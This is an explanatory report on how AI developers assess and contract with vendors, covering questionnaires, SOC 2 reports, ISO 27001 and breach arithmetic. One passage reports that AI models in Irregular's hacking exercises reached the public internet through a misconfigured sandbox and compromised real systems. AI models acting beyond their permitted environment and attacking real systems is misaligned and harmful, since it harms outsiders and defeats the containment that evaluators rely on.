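# How AI developers manage vendor security through assessments and contracts

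## Why AI developers depend on vendors, and how vendor security is managed

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These companies rent computing power, buy business software, pay other firms to find people who can grade a model's answers, and bring in specialists to test models before release. A vendor is a company that supplies goods, software or services to a developer under a direct contract, though some contracts say "supplier". Vendors need data or access to do their jobs, so some of what a developer most wants to protect is stored on machines it does not run and visible to people it did not hire. A vendor-caused breach is a loss of the developer's data or access that begins at a vendor.

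Buyers in many industries try to prevent such losses through third-party risk management, which means assessing vendors, setting contract terms for them and monitoring them. Buyers rely mostly on documents. A vendor fills in a questionnaire, provides an auditor's report and signs a contract, and the buyer uses these to decide whether to trust it with the data. How far that trust is justified depends on what each document can establish, which varies considerably.

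### What vendors hold

Data-labelling and expert-recruiting firms supply the human judgment that models learn from. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes how the start-up Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors and pairs them with AI developers; its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The experts have to see the tasks, the model's answers and the marking instructions. Together these show what a developer thinks its model does badly and how it is trying to fix it, which a rival would pay to know. The trade is growing fast. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor's revenue grew even though a breach in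 March had led Meta to suspend its work with the firm.

AI developers also depend on vendors for ordinary business software. OpenAI's published list of "sub-processors", the outside companies that process its customers' data, had 19 entries in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Snowflake stores data for analysis. Intercom and Salesforce provide customer support, and TaskUs, working from the Philippines, answers support requests and moderates content that OpenAI's models have flagged. Okta and WorkOS handle sign-in. An attacker who breaks into a support system can read customers' support requests, and one who breaks into a sign-in company may be able to get into customers' accounts.

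Six of the 19 companies provide cloud infrastructure, and these can hold almost everything, from users' conversations to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The number of places to protect can grow even when the vendor stays the same. OpenAI (2025) listed 16 countries in which Microsoft processed its customers' data as of April 2025, and by July 2026 there were 23. Anthropic cannot easily threaten to leave its cloud providers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came through those providers.

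Inference providers, which run trained models on their own machines for other companies, hold prompts, outputs and often keys to their customers' systems. One of them, Fireworks AI, found on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, sets out what three customers then reported:

- At Uber, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never fired.
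- At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key issued to Fireworks opened a store of records of what coding agents had done. Credentials left in those records led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's marketplace cache.
- Notion found transcripts of its AI chats in the exposed data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, counts this as the second security incident that Fireworks has disclosed.

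The key gave access to a store of records that contained more keys, so Cursor's loss had little to do with the service it was buying.

Testing firms hold the least data but may have the most sensitive access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gives outside laboratories early versions of its models before deployment so that they can look for dangerous abilities with their own methods. Neither testing nor labelling firms appear on OpenAI's list, which covers only companies that process customer data. Google Cloud's list does include a labelling firm, Innodata, with staff in India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Published lists therefore give only a minimum number of vendors, which can't be compared between developers.

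### What the buyer cannot see

A vendor knows how promptly it repairs its software and how carefully it screens its staff, but a buyer mostly doesn't know this before signing a contract. Three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, note in their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) that a vendor may have a short operating history, may refuse site visits, and may be unwilling or unable to share the information a buyer requests. Mercor, founded in 2023, is an example of a vendor with a short operating history.

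Security costs money, so if buyers cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one, the careless vendor can quote a lower price and win the work. Economists call the result adverse selection. An assessment reduces it only to the extent that careless vendors find the assessment harder to pass than careful ones do.

Once the contract is signed, the buyer faces a different problem, which economists call moral hazard. The buyer cannot see how much effort the vendor puts into security. Every hour the vendor spends on it reduces its profit, while much of the damage from a breach would fall on the buyer. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC note that using outside companies reduces a bank's direct control over an activity. They also warn against performance targets that reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy or compliance, since paying for the wrong results can make the problem worse.

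A buyer also can't judge a vendor's security by its breach record alone, because breaches are too rare. Suppose a careful vendor has a 2% chance of a breach each year and a careless one has a 6% chance. Over a three-year contract, the careful vendor has a 94% chance (0.98³) of avoiding a breach, and the careless one has an 83% chance (0.94³). If the buyer started out thinking it was equally likely to have hired either one, three years without a breach would lower its estimate of the chance that it had hired the careless one only from 50% to 47%.

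### The life of a vendor relationship

The bank regulators divide a vendor relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. Their guidance does not bind AI developers, but the stages suit any buyer.

During planning, the buyer sorts vendors by risk, using a complete list that gives a risk level for each vendor or for the activity it supports. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC want the closest oversight for critical activities, which include those that could cause significant harm if the vendor failed. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management*, a guide for community banks, likewise lets the depth of oversight vary with the bank and the relationship. For an AI developer, the useful basis for sorting vendors is what they will be able to access. A firm with access to an unreleased model needs more scrutiny than a caterer, and a vendor's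 size or fee is a poor guide to how much it needs.

Buyers cannot directly see how good a vendor's security is, so they assess it before signing a contract, a step the regulators call due diligence. In a security questionnaire, the vendor describes its own practices, and an answer that nobody else checks is a self-attestation. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's description of its system and on its security controls. An ISO 27001 certificate records a certification body's finding that the vendor's system for managing information security meets an international standard. A security rating is a score computed from what anyone can observe about the vendor over the internet. The regulators advise buyers to check whether the scope of a report or certificate matches the activity they are buying. If a vendor will not supply enough information, they suggest that the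 buyer document the gap and then find other evidence, add its own controls or choose a different vendor.

The contract obliges the vendor to meet the buyer's requirements. It usually contains or accompanies an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), which requires the vendor to keep specified information confidential. Other terms set security measures and a deadline for telling the buyer about incidents, and give the buyer a right to audit the vendor by inspecting its records, systems or premises. A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. OpenAI's *Supplier DPA*, its data-processing terms for vendors, defines "System" to include development, testing and staging environments as well as live ones, so duties that apply to systems also cover the non-live environments, where engineers tend to be less careful. The terms a buyer can get depend on its bargaining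 power. The bank regulators advise a buyer with little bargaining power to work out what risk the vendor's standard terms leave, then knowingly accept that risk or choose another vendor. A developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power has few other vendors to choose from.

Monitoring helps the buyer check security efforts by the vendor that it can't observe directly. The buyer reads each new audit report, tracks the vendor's security rating, uses its right to audit and follows up on incidents. Some contracts also provide for both companies to rehearse a breach together. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, part of its terms for business customers, states that Anthropic periodically assesses the risks of its own vendors, but doesn't specify how often or what the assessments cover.

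When a buyer leaves a vendor, the vendor returns or destroys the data and the buyer cancels every key and account. The buyer has to negotiate the vendor's obligations at the start, since it has little leverage over a company it is leaving. The buyer can rehearse its own part, and one of David's lessons from the Fireworks breach is to practise cutting a vendor off quickly.

### Promises, statements, checks and limits

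These instruments give the buyer four kinds of assurance: promises about the vendor's future conduct, statements of fact about how things are now, checks by someone other than the vendor, and technical limits that restrict what a person can do with the data regardless of what anyone has promised. A single document can combine them, and Anthropic's addendum, in which Anthropic is the vendor, contains all four.

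| Kind of assurance | Example from Anthropic's addendum | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Anthropic will notify the customer within 48 hours of becoming aware of a breach, and will delete customer data within 30 days of the contract's end, with some exceptions | The vendor breaks it, and the buyer may never find out |
| Statement of fact | Multi-factor authentication protects all access to systems that process customer data | It was wrong when the vendor made it, or has since become wrong |
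| Independent check | External auditors assess the security program every year, and customers can ask for the SOC 2 report | The auditors looked at other systems, or looked before something changed |
| Technical limit | Encryption of stored data, and separation of each customer's data from every other customer's | Someone configures it wrongly, or the attacker has a valid key |

A vendor's written statement that it encrypts data gives the buyer no more assurance than any other statement from the vendor. The buyer can be sure that a limit such as encryption is in place only if it sets or tests the limit itself, for instance by sending less data or by issuing a key that opens one folder and works only from the vendor's network. David recommends both. Even then the buyer has to get the details right, since Uber itself had built the environment that the attacker entered.

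Outside checks can reveal when AI providers break their promises about data retention. Many providers offer "zero data retention", a setting under which they promise not to keep a customer's prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dragos planted canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a unique marker, such as a false password, that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. The tokens revealed three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts, and cases in which the zero-retention setting had no effect. Dragos sells security products and has an interest in such findings, but the method is sound in principle, because a marker that resurfaces must have leaked from somewhere. However, the absence of an alarm does not prove that the provider deleted the prompt.

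### The arithmetic of many vendors

Questionnaires, audit reports and scores assess vendors one at a time. Trecia Knight, a security consultant, moderated a panel on the subject at the 2025 congress of ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. Knight argued that looking at vendors individually is a weakness of all three methods, and that the danger comes from accumulating dozens or hundreds of vendors.

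The accumulation is easy to work out if breaches are independent. Let each of N vendors have the probability p of a breach in a given year. One vendor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 50 vendors has an independent 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 10 vendors it is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. The 2% figure is illustrative, not measured, but whatever the exact rate, a risk that looks tolerable in each assessment can become more likely than not across a long list of vendors. Halving either the chance per vendor or the number of vendors lowers the 64% to roughly 40%.

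If each of 50 vendors has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 39%. If one of those vendors has a 30% chance instead, the total rises to 57%. A single bad vendor can undo much of the work done on the other 49, so developers have good reason to find it before signing a contract.

Thomas Lee, who heads the risk-modelling company VivoSecurity and attributes more than half of large data breaches to third parties, offered the same panel a simpler formula: the probability of a breach is 0.07 × N, where N is the number of vendors with which an organization shares data. The formula fails for larger values of N, giving an impossible 105% at 15 vendors. If each vendor had an independent 7% chance of a breach, the correct figure would be 66%. Multiplying one vendor's probability by N is a fair approximation when the product is small, but it counts years with two breaches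 twice, and the error grows with N. The formula makes better sense as an average number of breaches, about one for every 14 vendors, though ISC2's account doesn't give the period it covers or the derivation of 0.07. Lee called vendor breaches "a data management problem", and sharing data with fewer companies is still one answer to it after the correction.

The assumption that vendors fail independently is weaker. Vendors rent from the same clouds and use the same software, so they share fourth parties, the companies that vendors themselves depend on. Suppose each of the 50 vendors has a 1% annual chance of a breach of its own, plus a 1% chance of a breach through software they all use, whose failure would expose all of them. Each vendor's total risk is still about 2%. The chance of at least one breach falls from 64% to about 40%, but all 50 vendors fail together in one year out of a hundred,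 which would practically never happen if they failed independently. Shared dependencies leave the average number of breaches unchanged but concentrate them in fewer, much worse years.

AI developers also share vendors with each other. StackPosture (2026), a website that tracks sub-processor lists, counted 18 sub-processors for Anthropic in June 2026, and at least six of them are also on OpenAI's list: Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Intercom and WorkOS. WorkOS disclosed a hack in November 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). When a vendor is hacked, all its customers have to investigate in the same week whether they lost data, even though the hack alone doesn't show that any particular customer did.

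The clearest case so far involves Irregular, a firm that runs exercises in which AI models try to break into simulated computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but OpenAI said a misconfiguration gave its models a route to the public internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compromised real systems. Three of the best-resourced buyers in the industry therefore had the same failure from the same source, although these were not vendor-caused breaches in the usual sense, since the harm fell on outsiders and the developers lost no data. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular called the failure "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether it had affected any other client.

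## Security questionnaires and what vendors say about themselves

The cheapest way for a buyer to find out how a vendor protects data is to ask the vendor. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, a survey of people who manage vendor risk, found that 84% of their organizations used security questionnaires, more than used any other method. It also found that 12% used only questionnaires, so they relied entirely on what vendors said about themselves.

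### From question to score

Buyers usually build a questionnaire from a stock of questions, many of them adapted from published security standards, and choose questions that fit what the vendor does. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that supplies personnel software, which would get questions on privacy, cloud security and access control. A company that maintains hardware would get questions on physical access and insider threats. An AI developer would want to ask a labelling firm how it screens its freelancers and whether they can copy what is on their screens. Only about one in six programs in the RiskRecon survey sent a published set of questions unchanged. The rest had altered one or written their own. About 70% of questionnaires had between 11 and 100 questions, and a fifth were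 longer.

The buyer sends the questions as a spreadsheet or a link to a web form. The vendor's staff answer each question, usually with a yes or no and a comment, and attach any documents the buyer wants. A vendor with thousands of customers may not do this for each one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hands out a questionnaire it has already filled in, and Zoom's *Shared Assessments Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire* is a single set of answers for all its commercial customers.

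The buyer has to decide which answers are right before scoring them. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*, a guide to its risk-management software, notes that the published templates come without correct answers. A buyer might give each acceptable answer a point, weight the points by importance and add them up. The total can hide a serious weakness. For example, if only one of 100 equally weighted questions covers encryption, a vendor that encrypts nothing but does everything else well scores 99%.

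Some buyers therefore make certain questions pass-or-fail. For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify*, Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven US universities. One of the universities uses five such questions from its state government, two of them on security, and refuses to do business with a vendor that does not answer yes. Elsewhere, a bad answer is supposed to lead to repairs before the vendor starts work, but often it doesn't. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), 18% of organizations reported completing no repairs by that point, and only 16% reported completing 90% or more.

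### The standard sets

The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, dates from 2005, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025). Shared Assessments, a membership organization, publishes the SIG and charges companies $7,000 a year for it. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 areas of risk, including access control, staff security and AI. The questionnaire's length depends on the edition and how much the buyer sends. ComplyDog, a compliance company, puts the full library at 1,855 questions and notes that nobody sends all of them. Receiving the short Lite version suggests that the buyer considers the vendor lower-risk, while receiving the Core version suggests that the vendor will handle regulated data. The table below gives question counts for the 2026 edition from the website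 State of AI, though published counts often disagree.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that published that criticism of questionnaires, also publishes its own questionnaire, the Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) links the CAIQ's yes-or-no questions to a catalogue of 207 controls, which are specific safeguards such as requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. 6clicks' *Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire v4.1.0* has 261 questions, and a shorter version from the Cloud Security Alliance has 138.

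Universities can use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a free security questionnaire for vendors. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, developed it with two partner organizations. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* advises institutions to have a vendor complete it before they buy. SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?* counts 321 questions in the current version.

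| | SIG | CAIQ | HECVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assessing vendors of many kinds, especially for finance, healthcare and large companies | Assessing cloud services | Assessing vendors to universities and colleges |
| Who fills it in | The vendor, for one buyer or for all of them | The cloud provider | The vendor, at the institution's request |
| Questions | 128 (Lite), 627 (Core), 1,936 (Detail) | 261, or 138 in the Lite version | 321 |

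Recent editions of the SIG and HECVAT include more on AI than earlier ones. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025) describes the SIG's additions as a way to judge whether a vendor's use of AI is fair, transparent and accountable. An AI developer worried that a labelling firm will leak the developer's marking instructions would have to write its own questions about that risk.

### True answers that reveal little

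A vendor can accurately answer yes to a security question and still give the buyer almost nothing to act on. One HECVAT question is whether the vendor has dedicated information security staff or an information security office, and vendors are supposed to describe its size, talents and resources. Cursive Technology, an educational software company, answered yes in its *HECVAT* (2025) and mentioned a named security officer. Based on that answer, the officer could be an experienced specialist or a founder who also holds the title.

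Proctorio, whose software monitors online exams, answered yes when asked whether it had undergone an audit under SSAE 18, a US auditing standard, and added that its reports were available on request. The buyer learns from this answer that an audit took place, but not which systems the auditors examined or what they found.

Nour Eldin and colleagues contrast the question "Is there a documented access control policy?" with "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" A vendor can truthfully answer yes to the first even if nobody has opened the policy in years. The second is better because it is about what the vendor does, but "periodically" could mean every week or every three years.

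### What a vendor's own word is worth

One reason to send questionnaires anyway is that a false written answer may give the buyer grounds for a claim after a breach, particularly if the contract incorporates the answers. US defence contractors that inflate their self-assessed security scores can face fraud claims. Some contracts, including OpenAI's, require the vendor to answer.

A vendor can also use a customer's questionnaire to find gaps in its own security, according to *No Silver Bullet* (Asadi, Biering and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 16 practitioners from 15 small and medium-sized Danish software firms. Buyers also judge a vendor by the effort it puts into its answers. One university participant told Kelso and colleagues that two-word answers throughout made them doubt how serious the vendor was, while detailed ones gave some reassurance.

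How much a buyer learns from a yes depends on how many careless vendors would also say yes. Suppose half of all vendors are careless and every careful vendor answers yes to a question. If 30% of the careless ones also answer yes, then a yes lowers the chance that the vendor is careless from 50% to 23%. If 90% of them do, a yes lowers the chance only to 47%, about the same drop as after three years without a breach.

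Careless vendors have good reason to answer yes to a pass-or-fail question regardless of the truth, because a no ends the sale and a false yes has consequences only if somebody discovers it. One participant in the university study said, "if they're going to lie to you, you have no way to detect". Another complained of very ambiguous answers. Such answers also weaken the argument from liability, since a buyer would struggle to prove in court that a vendor's "periodic" reviews were not periodic.

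The Danish interviews cast doubt on the idea that answering a questionnaire makes a vendor examine its own security. Firms received between 75 and 300 questions at a time, which were similar but not identical from one customer to the next, and they found the work so repetitive that they preferred to get a certificate. A firm that copies its answers from the previous questionnaire isn't examining its security. One firm that took the questions seriously asked customers what they meant and found more than once that the customers didn't know. Those customers seemed to be asking because some standard required it.

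Answers also go out of date. Salesforce's *SIG Lite* (2021) for its messaging service Slack was still the latest version on the company's compliance site in January 2026. Many of the completed HECVATs in EDUCAUSE's former shared index had become outdated, according to its *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*.

Checking the answers would help with most of this, but few buyers have the staff. The median program in the RiskRecon survey assessed 50 vendors a year per full-time employee. If each of those vendors completed the HECVAT, the employee would receive about 16,000 answers a year, or 64 every working day. ProcessUnity found that 63% of organizations spend more than 40 hours of staff time on a single assessment. At 40 hours each, 50 assessments would take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year.

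Some universities supplement the questionnaire with a SOC 2 report or a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system with permission. Five of the 13 participants said they consult other universities before buying. These checks don't help when a purchase bypasses the security team. One university found departments buying $40-a-month cloud applications on their own. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the Danish study is equally small.

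### How far buyers believe the answers

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed 154 professionals in 2020. They recruited many at RiskRecon's own workshops and the rest through a trade association and a LinkedIn group. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in finance. In 81% of programs, at least three-quarters of vendors claimed perfect compliance with the buyer's requirements, yet only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors met them. Only 34% said they believed vendors' answers, and longer questionnaires did not make them less suspicious. The 81% figure is uncertain because the survey's charts also label it as the share of programs that rarely require repairs, which is a different finding.

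Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), again produced with RiskRecon, had 112 responses. Only 4% of respondents, four or five people, were highly confident that questionnaire answers matched reality. The samples were small and the two surveys describe the question differently, so the drop from 14% to 4% does not show that trust collapsed. Respondents who were not highly confident may still think most answers are true. RiskRecon sells security ratings, an alternative to questionnaires, and the 2020 survey reported that firms using ratings and other methods were more confident than those relying on questionnaires alone. Neither survey compared vendors' answers with their actual security, so both are evidence only of what buyers think.

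Many buyers struggle first to get any answer from vendors. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 practitioners for ProcessUnity, which sells software for assessing vendors. On average, respondents reported that 27% of vendors never reply, and 60% of organizations typically wait four months or longer for a response. Lack of vendor response was named as a cause of backlogs by 64%. Silence is hard to interpret because a vendor may be hiding something, lack staff or not need the customer. One Danish firm refused to give a small client certificates unless the client paid for them.

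These surveys may not be directly comparable. In ProcessUnity's survey, 90% of organizations reported at least one breach or security incident caused by a third party in the previous 12 months, compared with 23% in Cyentia's 2024 survey. The gap probably reflects differences in who responded or in what counted as an incident.

### Answers matched to insurance claims

The best evidence that self-reported answers contain useful information comes from an insurance broker. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, the company took organizations' answers to its own security questionnaire and matched them with its US cyber claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. After reducing the answers to yes or no, it calculated a "signal strength" for each question:

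signal strength = P(incident | no) / P(incident | yes).

A value of 2 means that organizations answering no were twice as likely to have an incident as those answering yes. The ratio alone does not show how much a buyer learns from an answer, because that also depends on how many organizations give it. If a is the share answering yes, s the signal strength and r the overall incident rate, then the incident rate among those answering yes is r / (a + (1 − a)s). Marsh McLennan put the overall rate at 9.6%. Assuming that this rate applies to the organizations that answered the questions, its figures imply the following:

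| Practice | Answered yes | Signal strength | Incident rate after a yes | Incident rate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools enforce secure settings across systems | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| Software manages administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 16% |

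The question about secure settings has by far the highest signal strength, but a yes lowers the estimated risk only from 9.6% to 8.1%, because nearly every organization answers yes. A no points to a much higher risk, though only 4% of organizations answered no, so that estimate may rest on few incidents. A yes on administrator rights cuts the estimated risk by more than half. Buyers can therefore learn most from a yes when the question is one that many honest vendors must answer no.

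Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, did surprisingly badly. Organizations that said they required it for administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that did not, with a signal strength of 0.85. Those that required it for remote logins had somewhat fewer incidents, at 1.25, and answering yes to all three questions about multi-factor authentication had the strongest link to fewer incidents, at 1.44. These are all correlations, and Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, although an organization that patches quickly, for example, probably does many other things well.

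Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the 2025 update compared thousands of organizations' answers with insurance claims. By then, many of the basic questions had become less useful. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organizations with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% in two years. The organizations may have improved that fast, or they may have learned which answers insurers want.

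Questions about extent and quality worked better. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control in reducing cyber risk* (2025) found that each 25% increase in the share of computers running software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than the ordinary kind. A buyer should therefore ask what percentage of computers a tool covers and which kind of authentication the vendor uses.

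Vendor risk management is one of the 12 controls that Marsh McLennan recommends, but the company's 2023 study did not test it. The study covered only nine controls, chosen because the company expected them to have a large effect on how often incidents happen. Vendor risk management is also absent from the 2025 top five, and the announcement gives no figure for it. Neither publication provides evidence on whether assessing vendors reduces a company's own incidents.

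Whether the results apply to vendor questionnaires depends on whether companies answer a broker as they answer a customer. Companies are tempted to say yes in both situations, since weak answers can lose them insurance or a sale. But lying to an insurer is riskier, because the insurer can investigate when the company makes a claim and may refuse to pay if the answers were false. A vendor's customer may never learn that its data leaked, let alone trace the leak to a false answer. The two also want different information, since an insurer asks about the whole company and its losses, while a customer cares mainly about the systems that will hold its data.

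Answers to customers are therefore probably less accurate than the ones Marsh McLennan analysed, but its results suggest that self-reported answers have some value. A direct test would match vendors' answers to customers with later breaches of those customers' data, but none of these studies did that.

### AI as reader and writer

Buyers are turning to AI to help them read vendors' answers. In ProcessUnity's survey, 44% of organizations used it to support vendor assessments, though more than half of those had adopted it only partially. Universities seem to be at an earlier stage. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), the announcement of an August webinar, describes security and privacy staff as exploring how AI might help them review answers.

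AI can also help choose the questions. Nour Eldin and colleagues had a language model label groups of similar questions by subject and purpose, so that a buyer could search the labels instead of the questions' wording. This matched questions to the right security area and scope better than searching for similar text did. However, only one of their six question sets was real, and they generated the other five with ChatGPT.

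*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) tested models by having them act as a security analyst at a medium-sized company and rate each business partner's risk from 0 to 10. Consistent ratings would save staff time, but if a model relies on a vendor's own answers and those answers are false, its ratings will be wrong even if they are consistent.

Vendors can use AI as well, and ProcessUnity recommends automation to help them respond faster. A model can draft hundreds of answers from a vendor's old questionnaires and policies, which should reduce the number of missing replies. It also makes detailed answers easier to produce, so detail is weaker evidence that anyone at the vendor has looked into the question. For buyers, AI may be most useful for comparing every answer with the vendor's audit report and flagging contradictions, which few teams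 have time to do, though errors or gaps in the report will limit what this check can find.

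## What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates establish

A buyer who doubts a vendor's answers can check them against an outside auditor's findings. Technology vendors usually offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. The two support different conclusions, though buyers often treat them as interchangeable. Each covers only the systems the vendor chose to include.

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, introduced SOC 2 in 2011. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) attributes its introduction to demand from regulators and company boards for independent reports on controls outside financial reporting. Only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC 2 report. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president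 Amy Pawlicki says that SOC 2 is an examination, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and not a certification. The examination has no pass mark, so a vendor can complete one even if the auditor finds serious failures. A buyer therefore learns very little from a SOC 2 badge on a vendor's website and needs to read the report.

### The parts of a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report usually opens with the auditor's opinion, which names the system, the criteria and the dates, and then gives a conclusion. In a clean ("unqualified") opinion, the auditor concludes that the vendor described its system fairly and that its controls were good enough to meet the criteria in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor makes an exception for stated problems, and in an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects the vendor's claims. An auditor who could not get enough evidence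 disclaims an opinion.

Management's assertion is the vendor's signed statement that its system description is accurate and its controls meet the criteria. The auditor tests that statement.

The vendor writes the system description, which covers the service, the machines and software behind it, the people who run it and the data it handles. The auditor checks that the description is accurate, but the vendor decides which system to describe, so a company with four products can commission a report on just one.

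The auditor judges the vendor's controls against the trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Pawlicki notes that an examination can cover any combination of them. The choice matters to an AI developer because the confidentiality criteria deal with how a vendor protects and disposes of information it has agreed to keep secret, such as marking instructions. The criteria set goals but do not prescribe particular controls. To restrict access to authorized people, one vendor may use hardware keys and weekly reviews while another uses passwords and a yearly review, and the auditor has to judge whether each is enough.

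The longest part of a full report lists each control, the auditor's test of it and the result. The auditor may ask staff about a control, watch it in use, inspect records or repeat the procedure. Asking is the weakest method, and Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that a rushed auditor may rely on staff's answers where the subject calls for more thorough work.

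An exception is a case where a control did not work as described. For example, the auditor might check 25 people who left the company and find that two of them kept their accounts for a week. The opinion can still be clean if the auditor considers the exceptions minor or finds that another control made up for them. A developer might disagree, particularly if the vendor employs thousands of short-term freelancers who can see the developer's tasks.

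An auditor's test can also find no exceptions when a control sometimes fails, and a single failure, such as an account that somebody forgot to close, may be enough to let an attacker in. If a control fails 5% of the time, an auditor who samples 25 cases at random has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of seeing no failures. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance is 7%.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the vendor's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For example, a Type I auditor might confirm that the vendor has a sound procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave, while a Type II auditor would also pick people who left during the period and check when their access ended.

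A Type I report is mostly useful for a young vendor that has no track record to test. A Type II report is better evidence, but it also describes the past. If the audit period ended in March and the buyer reads the report in December, nobody independent has checked the vendor's controls for the past eight months. Vendors often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", another self-attestation, which states that nothing important has changed.

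### Controls left to customers and providers

The auditor's conclusion usually depends on the customer operating some controls itself, such as closing the accounts of departing staff or protecting the keys that the vendor issues. The report lists these as complementary user entity controls. Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting* cites a 2024 benchmark study that found an average of 8.9 per SOC 2 report, and it advises readers to ask questions if a report has none. If a developer neglects one of these controls, a clean opinion gives it little assurance about the vendor control that depends on it. In the Fireworks breach, the attacker read Uber's data in an environment that Uber had built, and a report on the vendor would not normally cover the customer's side of such an arrangement.

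The vendor also relies on its own providers, which its SOC 2 report can handle in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the provider's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description names the provider's service and lists the controls the vendor assumes the provider has, but leaves out the provider's actual controls. Vendors generally carve out large cloud companies, which have little reason to take part in thousands of customers' examinations.

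A reader of a carve-out report therefore also needs the provider's own SOC 2 report, and has to check that it covers the assumed controls for the same period. That report may carve out further providers. In a chain of three companies, the developer could hold a clean opinion on each one even though none of the opinions covers a control that each company expected another to operate.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate adds

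ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to find security risks, decide what to do about them and check the results. The company sets the scope of the system, which may be the whole business or one office. It then assesses its risks and chooses controls to address them.

The company compares its chosen controls with the 93 in the standard's 2022 edition to check that it has not overlooked any. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, whether it has implemented them, and why it has excluded any of the 93. A firm that writes no software can exclude secure coding, for instance. The exclusions are often the most useful part for a buyer. A labelling vendor should not exclude controls on remote working if its freelancers work from home.

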